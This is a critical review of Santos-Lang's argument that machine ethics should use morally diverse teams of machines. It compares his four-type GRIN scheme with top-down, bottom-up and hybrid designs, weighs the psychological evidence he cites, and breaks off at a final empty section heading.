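# Santos-Lang's Moral Ecology: The Case for Morally Diverse Machines

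## Background and the rival designs: one moral theory, or several in one machine

*Moral Ecology Approaches to Machine Ethics* (2015) is a book chapter about how to design machines that make moral decisions. Its author, Christopher Charles Santos-Lang, is an inventor who went back to university to study philosophy. He argues that designers should build teams of machines that decide in different ways, as the best human teams do, instead of copying one ideal machine. The chapter appeared in van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection *Machine Medical Ethics*, which Springer released in September 2014, although it is dated 2015. The collection also contains full statements of the main rival designs.

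Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, separated it from the older field of computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers rather than what the machines do. They put aside whether a machine can really be moral, and asked only for machines that act as if they were. They worried that, because many teams build the parts of a complex system, no single person may fully grasp how the whole will respond to something new, and nobody can write out the right response in advance. Zhong, Song and colleagues, in *Computational Machine Ethics*, still describe the field in much the same way, as bringing moral philosophy into an agent's decision process.

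Medicine was a natural test case. Doctors largely agree that their goals are to relieve suffering, prevent disease and forestall death. Van Rysewyk and Pontier point out that there is less agreement about goals in business or law. Bioethics also already had a short list of principles: respect the patient's autonomy, do no harm, do good, and be just. And hospitals were short of staff and already trying out machines. Tatjana Kochetkova's opening chapter in the collection gives the standard example of a robot nurse that brings a patient her pills while she is watching her favourite programme. The patient snaps at it, and the robot has to decide whether to insist, come back later, or tell the doctor.

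### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) sorted the answers by the kind of procedure the machine would run. They had worked out the scheme with the consultant Iva Smit in an earlier paper, *Artificial Morality* (2005), and Wallach (2007) gives a compact version in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*.

In a top-down design, the designers choose an ethical theory and let it control the whole system. A top-down pill robot might follow the rule that a competent patient's refusal is final, and leave when such a patient waves it away. In a bottom-up design, the system tries things out and people reward the conduct they approve of, without anyone stating a principle. A bottom-up pill robot would remind patients at various times and in various tones, and keep the habits that the nurses marked as good. A hybrid machine combines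 the two, so it might learn from the nurses how and when to remind patients, but follow a fixed rule to call a nurse once a missed dose becomes dangerous.

Each pure design has a known weakness. Philosophers have argued for about three thousand years without settling on one theory, and a machine that had to add up all the consequences of an action would never finish. Bottom-up learning is slow, and it is unclear what goal the learner should have. Wallach cites a small experiment by Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network to label sentences such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" as acceptable or unacceptable. The mixed results suggested that the network would also need explicit principles, both to be accurate and to give reasons for its verdicts. Wallach concluded that no single strategy was likely to suffice. According to Santos-Lang, *Moral Machines* also concluded in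 favor of the hybrid.

In 2002, under the name Lang, Santos-Lang presented a paper called "Ethics for Artificial Intelligences" at a technology symposium in Wisconsin. On his website, he says that it was required reading for the Yale seminar series that grew into *Moral Machines*, and that readers misunderstood its positive half, on how an AI could be responsible. Publications by Wallach and his colleagues are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. Wallach led a Yale seminar series for bioethics interns, and his 2007 overview cites the paper for the point that doctors may feel uneasy about ignoring a machine's advice when a lawsuit could follow. In a later note, also titled *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences*, Santos-Lang granted that *Moral Machines* covered most of the same issues in more detail and with "less arrogance". He had also changed his mind about learning machines,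 and now thought that pessimism about their morals was no better founded than pessimism about the morals of our own children.

### One theory, done properly

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist, think a single moral theory can work if it is the right one. They use W. D. Ross's theory that we have several prima facie duties, each of which binds us unless a weightier duty overrides it in a given case. This theory can take both consequences and justice into account. The Andersons admit that Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority, so they set out to have a computer find one.

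In the Andersons' test problem, a health worker recommends a treatment and a competent adult patient refuses it. The worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. Three duties bear on the choice: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (not causing harm) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). The Andersons scored each option on each duty, from +2 for strong satisfaction to −2 for severe violation. They left out the worst violation of autonomy because neither option involved forcing treatment on the patient. Subtracting one option's scores from the other's gives 18 possible case profiles.

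Ethicists supplied the right answer for four of the 18 profiles. A learning program then searched for a logical rule that fit these answers. It started with the hypothesis that every option beats every other, and narrowed this until the rule accepted each right answer and rejected the same two options in reverse order. The finished rule gave the correct answer in the other 14 profiles. Under this rule, the worker should challenge a patient's refusal when the decision is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. The Andersons knew of nobody who had stated that principle before, though it was implicit in the four answers.

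They chose this domain because it is tiny, but they later used the rule elsewhere. They first put it into EthEl, a medication reminder, where "notify the overseer" replaces "try again", and then into a small humanoid robot that walks to the patient, brings the pills and sends an e-mail when a refusal becomes serious. The care-home robot they imagine uses the principle to choose every action, not just to veto bad ones. This includes deciding when to recharge, because a flat battery could leave a resident without help an hour later. Their later program, GenEth, does not use a fixed list of duties. It prompts an ethicist for dilemmas and verdicts, and flags a contradiction when two cases with identical scores get opposite verdicts. The ethicist must then decide whether a duty is missing or the scale is too coarse.

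This approach is attractive because people can read, dispute and correct the principle, and the machine can cite it to explain what it did. The Andersons add that a machine should not make decisions where ethicists really disagree.

Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock, in the chapter that follows, accept the Andersons' engineering but reject their theory. They would give the machine only one duty. Their "satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism" holds that happiness is the only good and that an action is right if its expected consequences are good enough, even if they are not the best possible. They argue from the Andersons' own case of Edith, a patient who is late taking her medicine.

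An hour after the dose was due, a reminder would do Edith no good yet and would irritate her slightly. Lucas and Comstock write this as (0, 0, −1), for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy in that order, against (0, 0, 2) for leaving her alone. The totals are −1 and 2, so EthEl keeps quiet. As the delay grows more dangerous the reminder's scores rise to (1, 1, −1) and then (2, 2, −1), and at that point EthEl speaks up. (The adding-up is their simplification. The rule that the Andersons' program learned compares the options duty by duty.)

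Lucas and Comstock's own machine, HedonMed, would start from the same expert judgments and so give much the same answers. It would treat Edith's autonomy as part of her happiness, since a sense of being in control matters a great deal to a good life, and would respect her refusal as long as doing so served her welfare. When short of time or facts, it would use rules of thumb, an idea they take from the philosopher R. M. Hare. The two machines differ when the calculation of happiness conflicts with a duty. EthEl follows the duty, while HedonMed keeps calculating and may eventually drop the duty if it is repeatedly outweighed. Lucas and Comstock object that the Andersons praise Ross's theory for allowing "needed exceptions", when a theory should itself establish whether those exceptions are needed.

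That is a fair criticism, but the reply provides little evidence. Lucas and Comstock had not built HedonMed and said that the technology for it did not yet exist. HedonMed matches EthEl in Edith's case because they would set its initial values to produce that match. They also switch standards, arguing for consequences that are good enough but calling for the greatest good in their last sentence.

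### Several kinds of reasoning in one machine

Van Rysewyk and Pontier believe that each approach fails when used alone. A strict utilitarian machine might sacrifice one patient for the benefit of others. Kant's duties protect the individual, but Kant wanted moral judgment free of emotion, and people with damage to a brain region involved in social emotion make abnormal choices in some moral dilemmas. Case-based reasoning, which judges a new case by its likeness to old ones, handles particulars better. Five professional ethicists gave Truth-Teller, a program that compares dilemmas about honesty, a mean mark of 6.3 out of 10 for reasonableness; two comparisons written by postgraduates averaged 8.2. But a system that works only from examples cannot easily critically evaluate the ones it started with, so Van Rysewyk and Pontier want to combine rules and cases.

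Their demonstration uses Silicon Coppélia, a program built mainly to model emotional intelligence. It holds a set of goals, each with a weight, and a set of numbers between −1 and 1 for how far an action helps or hinders each goal. For the medical experiment, which Pontier first ran with Johan Hoorn, the goals were the three duties from the Andersons' problem, and the program scored each action like this:

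score = sum over the three duties of (weight of the duty × how far the action serves it)

Pontier and Hoorn gave autonomy the highest weight, then non-maleficence, then beneficence. The printed scores imply weights of 1, about 0.75 and about 0.5. In the first case, trying again rates −0.5 on autonomy and 1 on each of the other duties, so its total is roughly −0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.75, close to the printed 0.76. They then added a rule by hand so that the machine would never question a fully autonomous patient. Judging by the totals, the rule adds two points to "accept".

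| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life; irrational fear of medicines | 0.76 | −0.8 |
| The same antibiotic; long-standing religious belief | 0.76 | 1.70 |
| Antibiotic against complications unlikely to be severe; religious belief | 0.13 | 2.37 |
| Drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus; false rumours about its safety | −0.26 | 0.26 |
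| Chemotherapy offering a few more months; has convinced himself he has no cancer | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth; resigned to being an outcast | 0.04 | −0.04 |

In all six cases, the higher score goes to the answer that van Rysewyk and Pontier take from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's 1989 book on deciding for patients. The machine was compared with these published answers and no clinicians took the same test, although van Rysewyk and Pontier describe the result as a match with human medical professionals.

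The machine did not have to understand the cases. It worked from 36 ready-made numbers (three duties, two options, six cases) that already reflected the hard part of the moral judgment, which is seeing that a refusal comes from fear and not from faith. Without the added rule, "accept" would have scored −0.3 in the second case, and the machine would have wrongly pressed a religious patient to change his mind. The last case is decided by a margin of a few hundredths of a point. The scoring has no learning step, so the only bottom-up part of the mixture is the ranking of the duties, which reflects how they fare in typical cases.

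That ranking came from the Andersons' account of what medical ethicists agree on. The Andersons' rule gives the same answers for all six patients, and HedonMed, which starts from expert opinion, presumably would too. Medicine was attractive as a test case because of this consensus, but the consensus also makes it a poor field for choosing between designs. The experiment shows that a hybrid can reproduce settled medical judgments, but it gives no reason to prefer a hybrid to a machine with one theory.

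### Where the mixture should sit

EthEl, HedonMed and Silicon Coppélia are also each a plan for one good decision-maker, which a manufacturer could then copy into every ward. The editors' preface groups Santos-Lang with the hybrid camp, and he does want several kinds of moral reasoning at work, but in different machines. He calls ranking or selecting options "evaluation", and his ecosystem approach spreads different kinds of evaluation across many machines and people, with no one kind ruling the rest. He names four kinds, ranging from following rules to generating random novelty.

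Santos-Lang explains the difference with the example of a nurse. In the abstract of *Moral Ecology Approaches to Machine Ethics*, he says that individual humans are hybrids. The nurse usually acts from empathy, but under stress the action of oxytocin, a hormone with a role in empathy, can falter in her brain, and she defers to objective rules instead. A hybrid machine likewise contains both ways of deciding and switches between them according to circumstances. But the nurse also works on a team, where some colleagues specialise in keeping care to a standard and others in keeping the hospital profitable, which frees her to specialise in looking after the patient in front of her.

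## Santos-Lang's argument for four kinds of machine

The nurse and her colleagues differ in how they "evaluate", a word Santos-Lang prefers to "moral". He came to regret using "ethics" and "morality" in his early work, because he thinks people define them in ways that favour their own side. The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that driving on the right-hand side of the road is a convention, and so less of a moral matter than feeding a hungry stranger. Santos-Lang thinks this favours liberals, because they care less about convention. By contrast, the philosopher Elliott Sober, once Santos-Lang's academic adviser, argued that not pricking yourself with a pin is less moral because you want to avoid it anyway and need no convention to tell you to.

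Santos-Lang applies the word "evaluation" to every decision, even those made by things that few people would call moral agents. His example is the Geiger counter in Schrödinger's thought experiment, which determines whether a cat lives or dies without having any rules, virtues or goals. He needs a word this broad because one of his four kinds of machine makes decisions by chance. But this creates a problem, because if evaluation is not the same thing as morality, a team could need several kinds of evaluation to work well and still behave badly.

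### The four types

Santos-Lang calls his four types gadfly, relational, institutional and negotiator, or GRIN for short. He built them by extending Wallach and Allen's division of machines into top-down and bottom-up. As he reads that division, programmers rely on the output of a top-down machine but expect a bottom-up machine's output to be unpredictable. Wallach and Allen had already divided top-down machines into those that follow duties and those that weigh consequences. Santos-Lang also divided bottom-up machines, by the source of their unpredictability.

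A gadfly generates random novelty. Santos-Lang's example is the mutator in evolutionary computing, a component that makes random changes to candidate solutions. Gadflies never settle on a goal, so engineers mostly use them inside larger systems, where they can help a search escape a solution that is better than any similar one but not the best overall.

A relational evaluator is unpredictable because its output depends on its place in a network. The paper's example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each change according to the cells around them. In John Conway's Game of Life, every cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies when it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. Nothing is random after the start, but with the right starting pattern the grid can carry out any computation.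 In a hospital, a relational machine might treat some users better than others, as a personalised interface does.

An institutional evaluator applies fixed rules the same way every time, like a calculator, which never unlearns arithmetic or experiments with it. A negotiator learns, and people rely on it to maximise something measurable, as a stock-trading program maximises profit.

Santos-Lang classes the negotiator as top-down, although Wallach and Allen class machines that learn as bottom-up. The owner of a trading program may not know what it will do on a given day, but can count on it to pursue profit. By this standard, a pill robot that keeps the habits nurses reward is a negotiator, and so top-down. A robot that learns from nurses and also follows a fixed rule is a hybrid for Wallach and Allen, but it may contain nothing that Santos-Lang would call bottom-up.

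The borders between the types are not sharp. In *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* (2014), Santos-Lang gives a single cell of the Game of Life as an example of a relational machine. But that cell always follows a simple rule, and anyone who knows the state of its neighbours can predict it perfectly, which seems institutional. He would answer that the rule is subjective because the cell responds only to its own surroundings. But a calculator also responds only to the keys someone presses. He admits that GRIN is simplistic, and compares it to sorting an ecosystem's life into plants, grazers, predators and parasites.

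### A trading machine and what controls it

The 2014 article also contains his most useful example, a design for a machine that trades for profit. To make a trade, the machine passes its trading rules, the current prices and a list of what it owns to a component called the rule engine, which works out how much to trade. The rule engine is institutional because the same inputs always produce the same trade.

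The machine also improves its rules in an endless loop. A mutator, which is a gadfly, changes them at random. It might turn "buy when the price falls by 5%" into "buy when the price falls by 4%". The machine then tries both versions in simulated trading, throws away the one that earned less, and starts again with the other. Santos-Lang says that each generation of rules can earn more than the last and never less. That is true in the simulation, but rules that did well on old prices may lose money if the real market changes.

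The components have to stay different from each other. If the mutator followed fixed rules, the machine would stop finding anything new. If the rule engine acted at random, the machine could no longer determine which version was better, and its rules might get worse. If either component began to learn, it could impose a competing goal.

So the machine contains a gadfly and an institutional part, but Santos-Lang classes the whole as a negotiator because the loop that compares profits controls everything else. He classes every evaluator by its highest level, the one that ultimately controls its behaviour. Atoms and neurons are relational, but when he calls a person or a machine relational, he is describing how it deals with its users. At that level, most medical machines are institutional. He suggests this may be because executives and managers buy them and want obedience. He therefore thinks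 that common complaints about medical machines, such as their lack of empathy, are really about the institutional type.

This is also his answer to anyone who would put all four types into a hybrid machine. When two kinds of reasoning conflict, something has to decide between them, and whatever decides determines the machine's type. By this test, Silicon Coppélia is institutional, because fixed weights and a hand-written rule settle its results. EthEl is institutional too, even though a learning program produced its rule, while HedonMed would be a negotiator. Diversity therefore requires separate machines that can conflict, with no type completely ruling the others.

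The answer rules out those three machines, but not every hybrid. A machine could have one module of each type and settle conflicts by majority vote. Santos-Lang could say that the voting rule makes the machine institutional. But hospitals also settle conflicts by procedure, so by the same reasoning a hospital full of diverse machines would be a single institutional evaluator. If he replied that the hospital leaves its members free to resist one another, a designer could give the modules the same freedom. The important thing is whether one type controls the rest, which does not depend on whether they share a machine.

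His view of people also creates a problem here. If his nurse can change type under stress, a machine can too. He can still argue that team members do better when they specialise, but he cannot establish that claim about results by classifying machines.

### Why he distrusts the mathematical defence

People who defend diversity usually argue that something measurable, such as a survival rate, would fall if the members of a group became more alike. A varied group can withstand more kinds of attack, for example, and has access to more innovations. Santos-Lang accepts that such arguments can be valid and valuable, but he regards them all as negotiator reasoning, because they treat diversity as a way to maximise a number and imply that somebody could calculate the best mix. He thinks that if people justified diversity only in this way, negotiators would end up in charge and the diversity would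 be lost. He overstates what these arguments imply, since someone can show that a uniform group does worse without knowing which mix is best.

Santos-Lang uses the history of American forests to warn against calculating an optimal mix of machines. By his account, wildfires used to burn about 10% of California's forests each year and destroy all but the tallest trees. *Prehistoric fire area and emissions from California's forests, woodlands, shrublands, and grasslands* (Stephens, Martin and Clinton, 2007), which he cites, estimated that 1.8 million hectares burned annually in the state before 1800, but this includes shrubland and grassland. He says that in the 20th century the United States tried to suppress fires completely, and medium-sized trees multiplied. When these new forests did catch fire, even the tallest trees burned. Santos-Lang concludes that an attempt to protect diversity backfired,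 and that calculating the mix would repeat the mistake.

The actual history is more complicated. According to Donovan and Brown's *Wildfire Management in the U.S. Forest Service* (2005), the US Forest Service mainly wanted to protect timber. Before it turned to total suppression, it also used a negotiator's method. From 1916, its economic principle was to spend on each fire in proportion to what the fire threatened, to minimise the sum of costs and damage. In practice, crews often let fires burn on land that seemed to have little value.

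In 1935, after several disastrous seasons, the head of the service, F. A. Silcox, issued an order that shows how an institutional evaluator works. In dangerous weather, crews were to attack every fire everywhere, and if a fire got away from them, to aim to control it by ten o'clock the next morning. Spending could still vary with the value of the land, but whether to fight a fire was no longer a matter of judgment. Earl Loveridge, in *The Fire Suppression Policy of the U.S. Forest Service* (1944), explained that officials did not want to leave this decision to short-term employees, who each had their own idea of what was worth saving. He compared the order to a ship's practice of testing every link of the anchor chain each time the anchor came up, even if a sailor had tested it a few hours before.

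Silcox did defend the order by predicting that total costs and losses would fall, and a trial in the Southwest supported him. Over five years of prompt suppression, the average area burned dropped from 18,146 acres a year to 6,290, and firefighting costs dropped slightly, from $57,814 to $55,125. But five years is too short to show what happens when fuel builds up in a forest for decades. Santos-Lang is right that a calculation helped to justify the policy, but calculation also helped to end it. Donovan and Brown explain that by the 1970s the service could not show that its rising spending had reduced the damage. It scrapped the policy in 1978 and from then on had to support its budget requests for fire preparations with cost-benefit analysis. The episode fits Santos-Lang's view that no single kind of evaluation should dominate, but it counts against rule-following at least as much as against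 negotiation.

### Six arguments, and a seventh

To avoid relying on negotiator reasoning, Santos-Lang tries to show that each type is inadequate from its own perspective. He offers six arguments and supports each with secular evidence and verses from the scriptures of several religions.

| Argument | What it claims | Types it tells against |
|---|---|---|
| Against individual evaluation | Good evaluation has to come from something greater than oneself | Negotiator, relational |
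| Against reason | Nobody can perfect our powers of reasoning | Negotiator, institutional |
| Social innovation | Reformers can improve on inherited norms | Relational, institutional |
| Against measurement | Pursuing a measurable goal escalates desire and competition | Negotiator |
| Rules against rule-following | Some time-tested rules demand things, such as love, that go beyond following rules | Institutional |
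| Imitating non-imitators | The role models at the centre of a network do not imitate other role models | Relational |

Santos-Lang argues against measurement by citing research on how people get used to what they gain and then want more. He also cites scripture, including the remark in Ecclesiastes that a person who loves silver will never have enough of it. He argues against pure rule-following by pointing out that science requires exploration and that Leviticus requires people to love their neighbours. An institutional machine that took either requirement seriously would have to do something other than apply rules. He argues against individual evaluation by citing the butterfly effect, in which a tiny change to a system such as the weather has large and unforeseeable results. He also cites the story in Luke of a rich man who plans bigger barns for his harvest and dies that same night.

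None of the six counts against gadflies. Santos-Lang thought it obvious that gadflies depend on the other types, but in the 2014 article he filled the gap with a seventh: "Any true deviant will deviate from deviance." A machine that always broke with convention would be following a convention of its own. This is a play on words, because a mutator makes random changes and does not try to be different. His trading machine is a better illustration, because without a loop to discard the bad changes, the mutator would have no way to improve the rules.

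### How much weight the evidence bears

Santos-Lang claims that all seven have scientific, mathematical or historical proofs, which is too strong. The argument against reason relies on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, can neither prove nor disprove some statements of arithmetic. Santos-Lang takes this to mean that formal reasoning will never discern all truth, which is fair if he means that no single system can.

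But a stronger system may prove what a weaker one cannot, so Gödel did not find a truth that lies beyond all reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the example of a result about sequences of numbers that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. In 1982 other mathematicians showed that the standard axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove it. Gödel's theorem also has little to do with nursing, since a short list of answers covers every case in the Andersons' treatment problem. And a team of programs can run as one larger program, so Gödel's limit applies to an ecosystem of computers as much as to any computer in it.

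Santos-Lang also cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as evidence that individuals cannot predict the consequences that matter. The principle concerns pairs of quantities, such as a particle's position and momentum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle*, the more precise the value of one, the less precise the value of the other. For something as large as a patient or a pill, the effect is far too small to notice. The butterfly effect is a better reason to be modest about forecasts, but it is a problem for every type of machine. Fixed rules also have unforeseen consequences, and a negotiator can allow for the limits of its predictions, as HedonMed would by falling back on rules of thumb.

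Santos-Lang objects to relational evaluators by saying that experiments by the psychologist Paul Slovic found worse average health outcomes when people applied empathy to public health decisions. The work he cites, Slovic's *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* (2007), is about genocide and why statistics of mass death leave people unmoved. Slovic concludes that moral feelings alone are not enough, and looks to moral argument and international law. This supports the idea that empathy needs to be supplemented with rules, but it is weak evidence about a relational machine on a hospital ward.

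Santos-Lang cites scriptures to show that the six arguments matter to whole societies. He looked for a long-lasting religion that did not maintain evaluative diversity, because finding one would have shown that a society can survive without such diversity. He examined eight texts, including the Hebrew Bible, the Bhagavad Gita, the Analects of Confucius and the Quran, and found the same six teachings in each. Although he treats the texts as products of independent cultures, the New Testament builds on the Hebrew Bible, the Quran draws on both, and two of the eight texts are Buddhist.

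He also chose the verses himself, and grants that they need interpretation. From the Bhagavad Gita, for instance, he quotes one verse against people who discard scriptural injunctions and another against people who cling to the letter of the Vedas. If he counts this mix as the balance he has in mind, almost any long and varied book would pass the test. Because he did not study religions that died out, he cannot tell whether these teachings helped the others to last.

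The arguments from measurement and social innovation are stronger. People distort their behaviour to meet targets, and inherited norms have often been wrong. But a type of machine can have faults and still be good enough for a particular job, as a calculator is. And even if each of the four types is inadequate alone, the four together may still be inadequate.

Santos-Lang concedes that his case depends on his list of four kinds of evaluation. If someone found a fifth kind that was viable by itself, it could undermine the justification, much as the case for protecting the environment would weaken if humanity could survive alone. He responds that philosophers might then find an argument against the fifth kind too. He thinks ethicists should spend their time identifying new forms of evaluation and their weaknesses, and his conclusion is provisional until they have done so. His list looks incomplete,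 because he recognises chance and position in a network as sources of unpredictability but not complexity, which worried Allen, Wallach and Smit.

### Lasting disagreement and moral knowledge

Santos-Lang thinks successful human teams are capable of "intractable disagreement", and he wants software to be capable of it too. Some philosophers think such disagreement threatens ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces the worry to Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because what one person thinks is good, another thinks is bad. The modern version, which Santos-Lang takes from John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, is that moral disagreements nobody can resolve would be evidence that there are no moral facts, or that we cannot know them.

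Santos-Lang answers by comparing ethics to a courtroom. The prosecution and the defence disagree in every trial, yet nobody infers that guilt is unknowable. Their disagreement shows that the process for discovering guilt is working. He adds that if moral knowledge were impossible, people would disagree more randomly than they do. He thinks results from his questionnaire, the GRINSQ, suggest that people keep forming the same few sides, like the two sides in court. He infers that correct evaluation is possible, though perhaps only for a group.

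The comparison does show that lasting disagreement and knowledge can coexist. The regular pattern proves less, because tastes in food also follow patterns, and there need be no fact about which taste is correct. Expecting disagreement does not commit anyone to moral facts either. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, starts from a similar premise, that we should expect plenty of moral disagreement if moral facts exist independently of our minds. He argues that there is little, and concludes that there are no such facts.

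The comparison also leaves out the judge, who has the authority to end a trial with a verdict. It is unclear who would have that authority in an ecosystem where no type rules the others.

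## Do people and machines decide in different ways, and does the mixture help?

Santos-Lang's case also depends on the testable claims that people specialise in different kinds of evaluation, as his nurse does, and that groups with several kinds of evaluator do better than uniform groups. In *Moral Ecology Approaches to Machine Ethics* he supports these claims with findings from psychology, economics, genetics and engineering, most of which he describes in a sentence or two.

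### Stable types or changing situations

Santos-Lang's first piece of evidence is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each volunteer, the "teacher", to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The volunteers did not know that the learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Santos-Lang writes that many repetitions have shown that 34–39% of people evaluate in ways that are not vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. He suggests that these people may protect society from those who try to manipulate it.

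The numbers match two averages that the psychologist Thomas Blass gives in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Obedience Experiments at 50*. About 61% of people obeyed fully in American studies and 66% elsewhere, so 39% and 34% resisted. But obedience rates differ widely between countries. A textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges gives 42% for India and about 80% for Germany and Austria.

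Obedience varied even more within Milgram's own work. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of his conditions, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% went all the way to 450 volts. The rate depended heavily on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the volunteer reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
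| Standard version: the learner cries out from another room | 25 of 40 |
| The volunteer holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The learner is the volunteer's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| The volunteer chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

The table compares different groups of people, so it doesn't show what any one person would have done in another arrangement. But if the groups were alike, more than half of the volunteers would have obeyed in the standard version and refused after seeing two others refuse. Santos-Lang could reasonably reply that a person of a stable type may still act differently in different situations. A relational evaluator, for example, might well follow his peers or spare a friend. But then a single test can't establish a person's type, so the 34–39% is not a count of people who resist by nature.

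According to the historical account in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Milgram also influenced the percentage by carefully adjusting his procedure to produce high rates of obedience. Other procedures produce hardly any resistance. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers, or 3.3%, disobeyed. Of the 27, 21 had prosocial reasons and the other six did not, so people who behave the same way may be evaluating differently.

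Santos-Lang's second example is the public goods game. He cites Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), in which four players each receive 20 units of money. Every unit a player puts into a common project pays 0.4 units to each of the four. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 units. If one player keeps his 20 while the others contribute everything, he ends up with 44 and they end up with 24. In some rounds, players can also pay to reduce another player's earnings.

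Santos-Lang says that the game separates "free riders", who consistently contribute nothing, from "enforcers", who consistently pay to punish them, and from everyone else. Fehr and Gächter's players don't fall so neatly into these groups. More than four in five punished somebody at least once, and changing the rules to allow punishment turned many reluctant contributors into cooperators, with the same people contributing much more in rounds that allowed it than in rounds that did not.

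Santos-Lang adds that everyone's profit drops when the rules stop enforcers from punishing. Whether it does depends on how long the game lasts. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, found that punishment raised earnings over 50 rounds but not over ten, because players first had to pay to punish. Santos-Lang concedes that the game shows no benefit from free riders.

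Santos-Lang also cites a study of American twins, Alford, Funk and Hibbing's *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005), which found that genes account for 43% of the variance in agreement with conservative attitudes. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can estimate the genetic share by doubling the difference between the correlations in the two groups. For instance, correlations of 0.65 for identical twins and 0.435 for fraternal twins would give 2 × 0.215 = 0.43. The method assumes that both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings.

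Twin studies of attitudes are better evidence of lasting differences than the experiments, but the differences are in opinions on matters such as school prayer and the death penalty. One person may support the death penalty because a rule demands it, another because she expects it to reduce crime, and a third because her family does. The studies don't distinguish between these reasons. The attitudes also form a scale rather than a set of types, with most people somewhere along it.

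The nurse Santos-Lang describes changes her approach under stress, and the evidence fits a modest view in which people have leanings that situations often override. Such leanings may be enough for a hospital team, whose members only need to differ most of the time, but they don't show that people fall into distinct types.

### The GRIN Self-Quiz

Santos-Lang tried to measure the four types directly with the GRINSQ, which assigns each person one type and a significance score for how much confidence the result deserves. He previewed the findings in his 2014 article, after submitting the full study to psychology journals, and later posted the study on the research-sharing site figshare as *Measuring evaluative computational differences in humans* (Santos-Lang, 2016).

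He recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, as he explains on the data page, *Validation study for GRINSQ*. He compared their results with three existing tests. One was a short test of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people care about such things as loyalty, authority and preventing harm, and the Moral Judgment Test measures how predictably they reason about dilemmas. In the preview, Santos-Lang reported these statistically significant relationships among American internet users:

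| Type | Personality | Moral concerns and politics | Religion and way of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadfly | More open | Liberal; less concerned with authority, loyalty and sanctity | Conversion away from Christianity; artistic career |
| Relational | More agreeable | More concerned with care | Identifies with romance and child care |
| Institutional | None listed | Conservative; more concerned with authority and sanctity | Conversion to Christianity |
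| Negotiator | Less agreeable | Identifies with civics and politics | Conversion away from Christianity |

Santos-Lang also reported that negotiators and gadflies were far more likely to be accused of crime or other serious betrayals of trust. The preview doesn't give the number of people or the size of any relationship, and in a large sample even a tiny correlation can be statistically significant. In the abstract of the 2016 paper, he reports evidence that the quiz is reliable and valid, and concludes that people specialise by type.

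No one seems to have independently replicated *Measuring evaluative computational differences in humans*, and its PhilArchive entry lists no citations. Retesting people a year later would be especially useful, to see whether they get the same type. Rehren (2020), in a master's thesis at Duke University, pointed out that researchers often treat stability over time as a signature of moral judgment but had rarely tested it.

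The larger problem is that Santos-Lang built the quiz around four types and then treated its results as confirmation that people come in the same four types as machines. He found many people of each type with high significance scores. But a quiz about the four seasons would also find people who clearly prefer each one, and that wouldn't show that there are four kinds of people. He allows that a low score may mean that someone belongs to an undiscovered type or misunderstood the questions, so hardly any answer could count against the four types.

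The correlations with other tests show that the quiz measures something, but it may be a trait psychologists had already named, since a gadfly might just be a person who scores high on openness. Liking new things is also different from producing random output, as a gadfly machine does. A researcher could test whether a person evaluates like a gadfly by presenting similar dilemmas many times and seeing how predictable the answers are. To find out how many types there are, researchers could collect many decisions and look for clusters without assuming a number. Walker, Frimer and Dunlop did something like this in *Varieties of moral personality* (2010), which Santos-Lang cites, and divided people of outstanding moral character into at least three groups.

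### Wilde's prize-winning teams

Even if people don't fall into four types, mixed groups might still do better. Santos-Lang's most striking figure comes from Douglass Wilde, who taught design at Stanford. In the chapter, Santos-Lang writes that engineering teams become three times less able to win design competitions if they lose personality diversity. In the 2014 article, he writes that diverse teams "win thrice as much".

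Wilde used a questionnaire derived from Carl Jung's theory of personality to put his students into teams. He reported that the share of Stanford teams that won prizes in a national competition roughly tripled after he began doing this. He compared later classes with earlier ones rather than mixed teams with uniform teams from the same class, so better students, better teaching or more experience of the competition could explain some of the rise. Wilde also mixed personalities, so Santos-Lang has to add the claim that many differences in personality are differences in evaluation. Santos-Lang argues this for openness and agreeableness, two of the Big Five personality traits, but Wilde did not use the Big Five.

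### Diverse searchers

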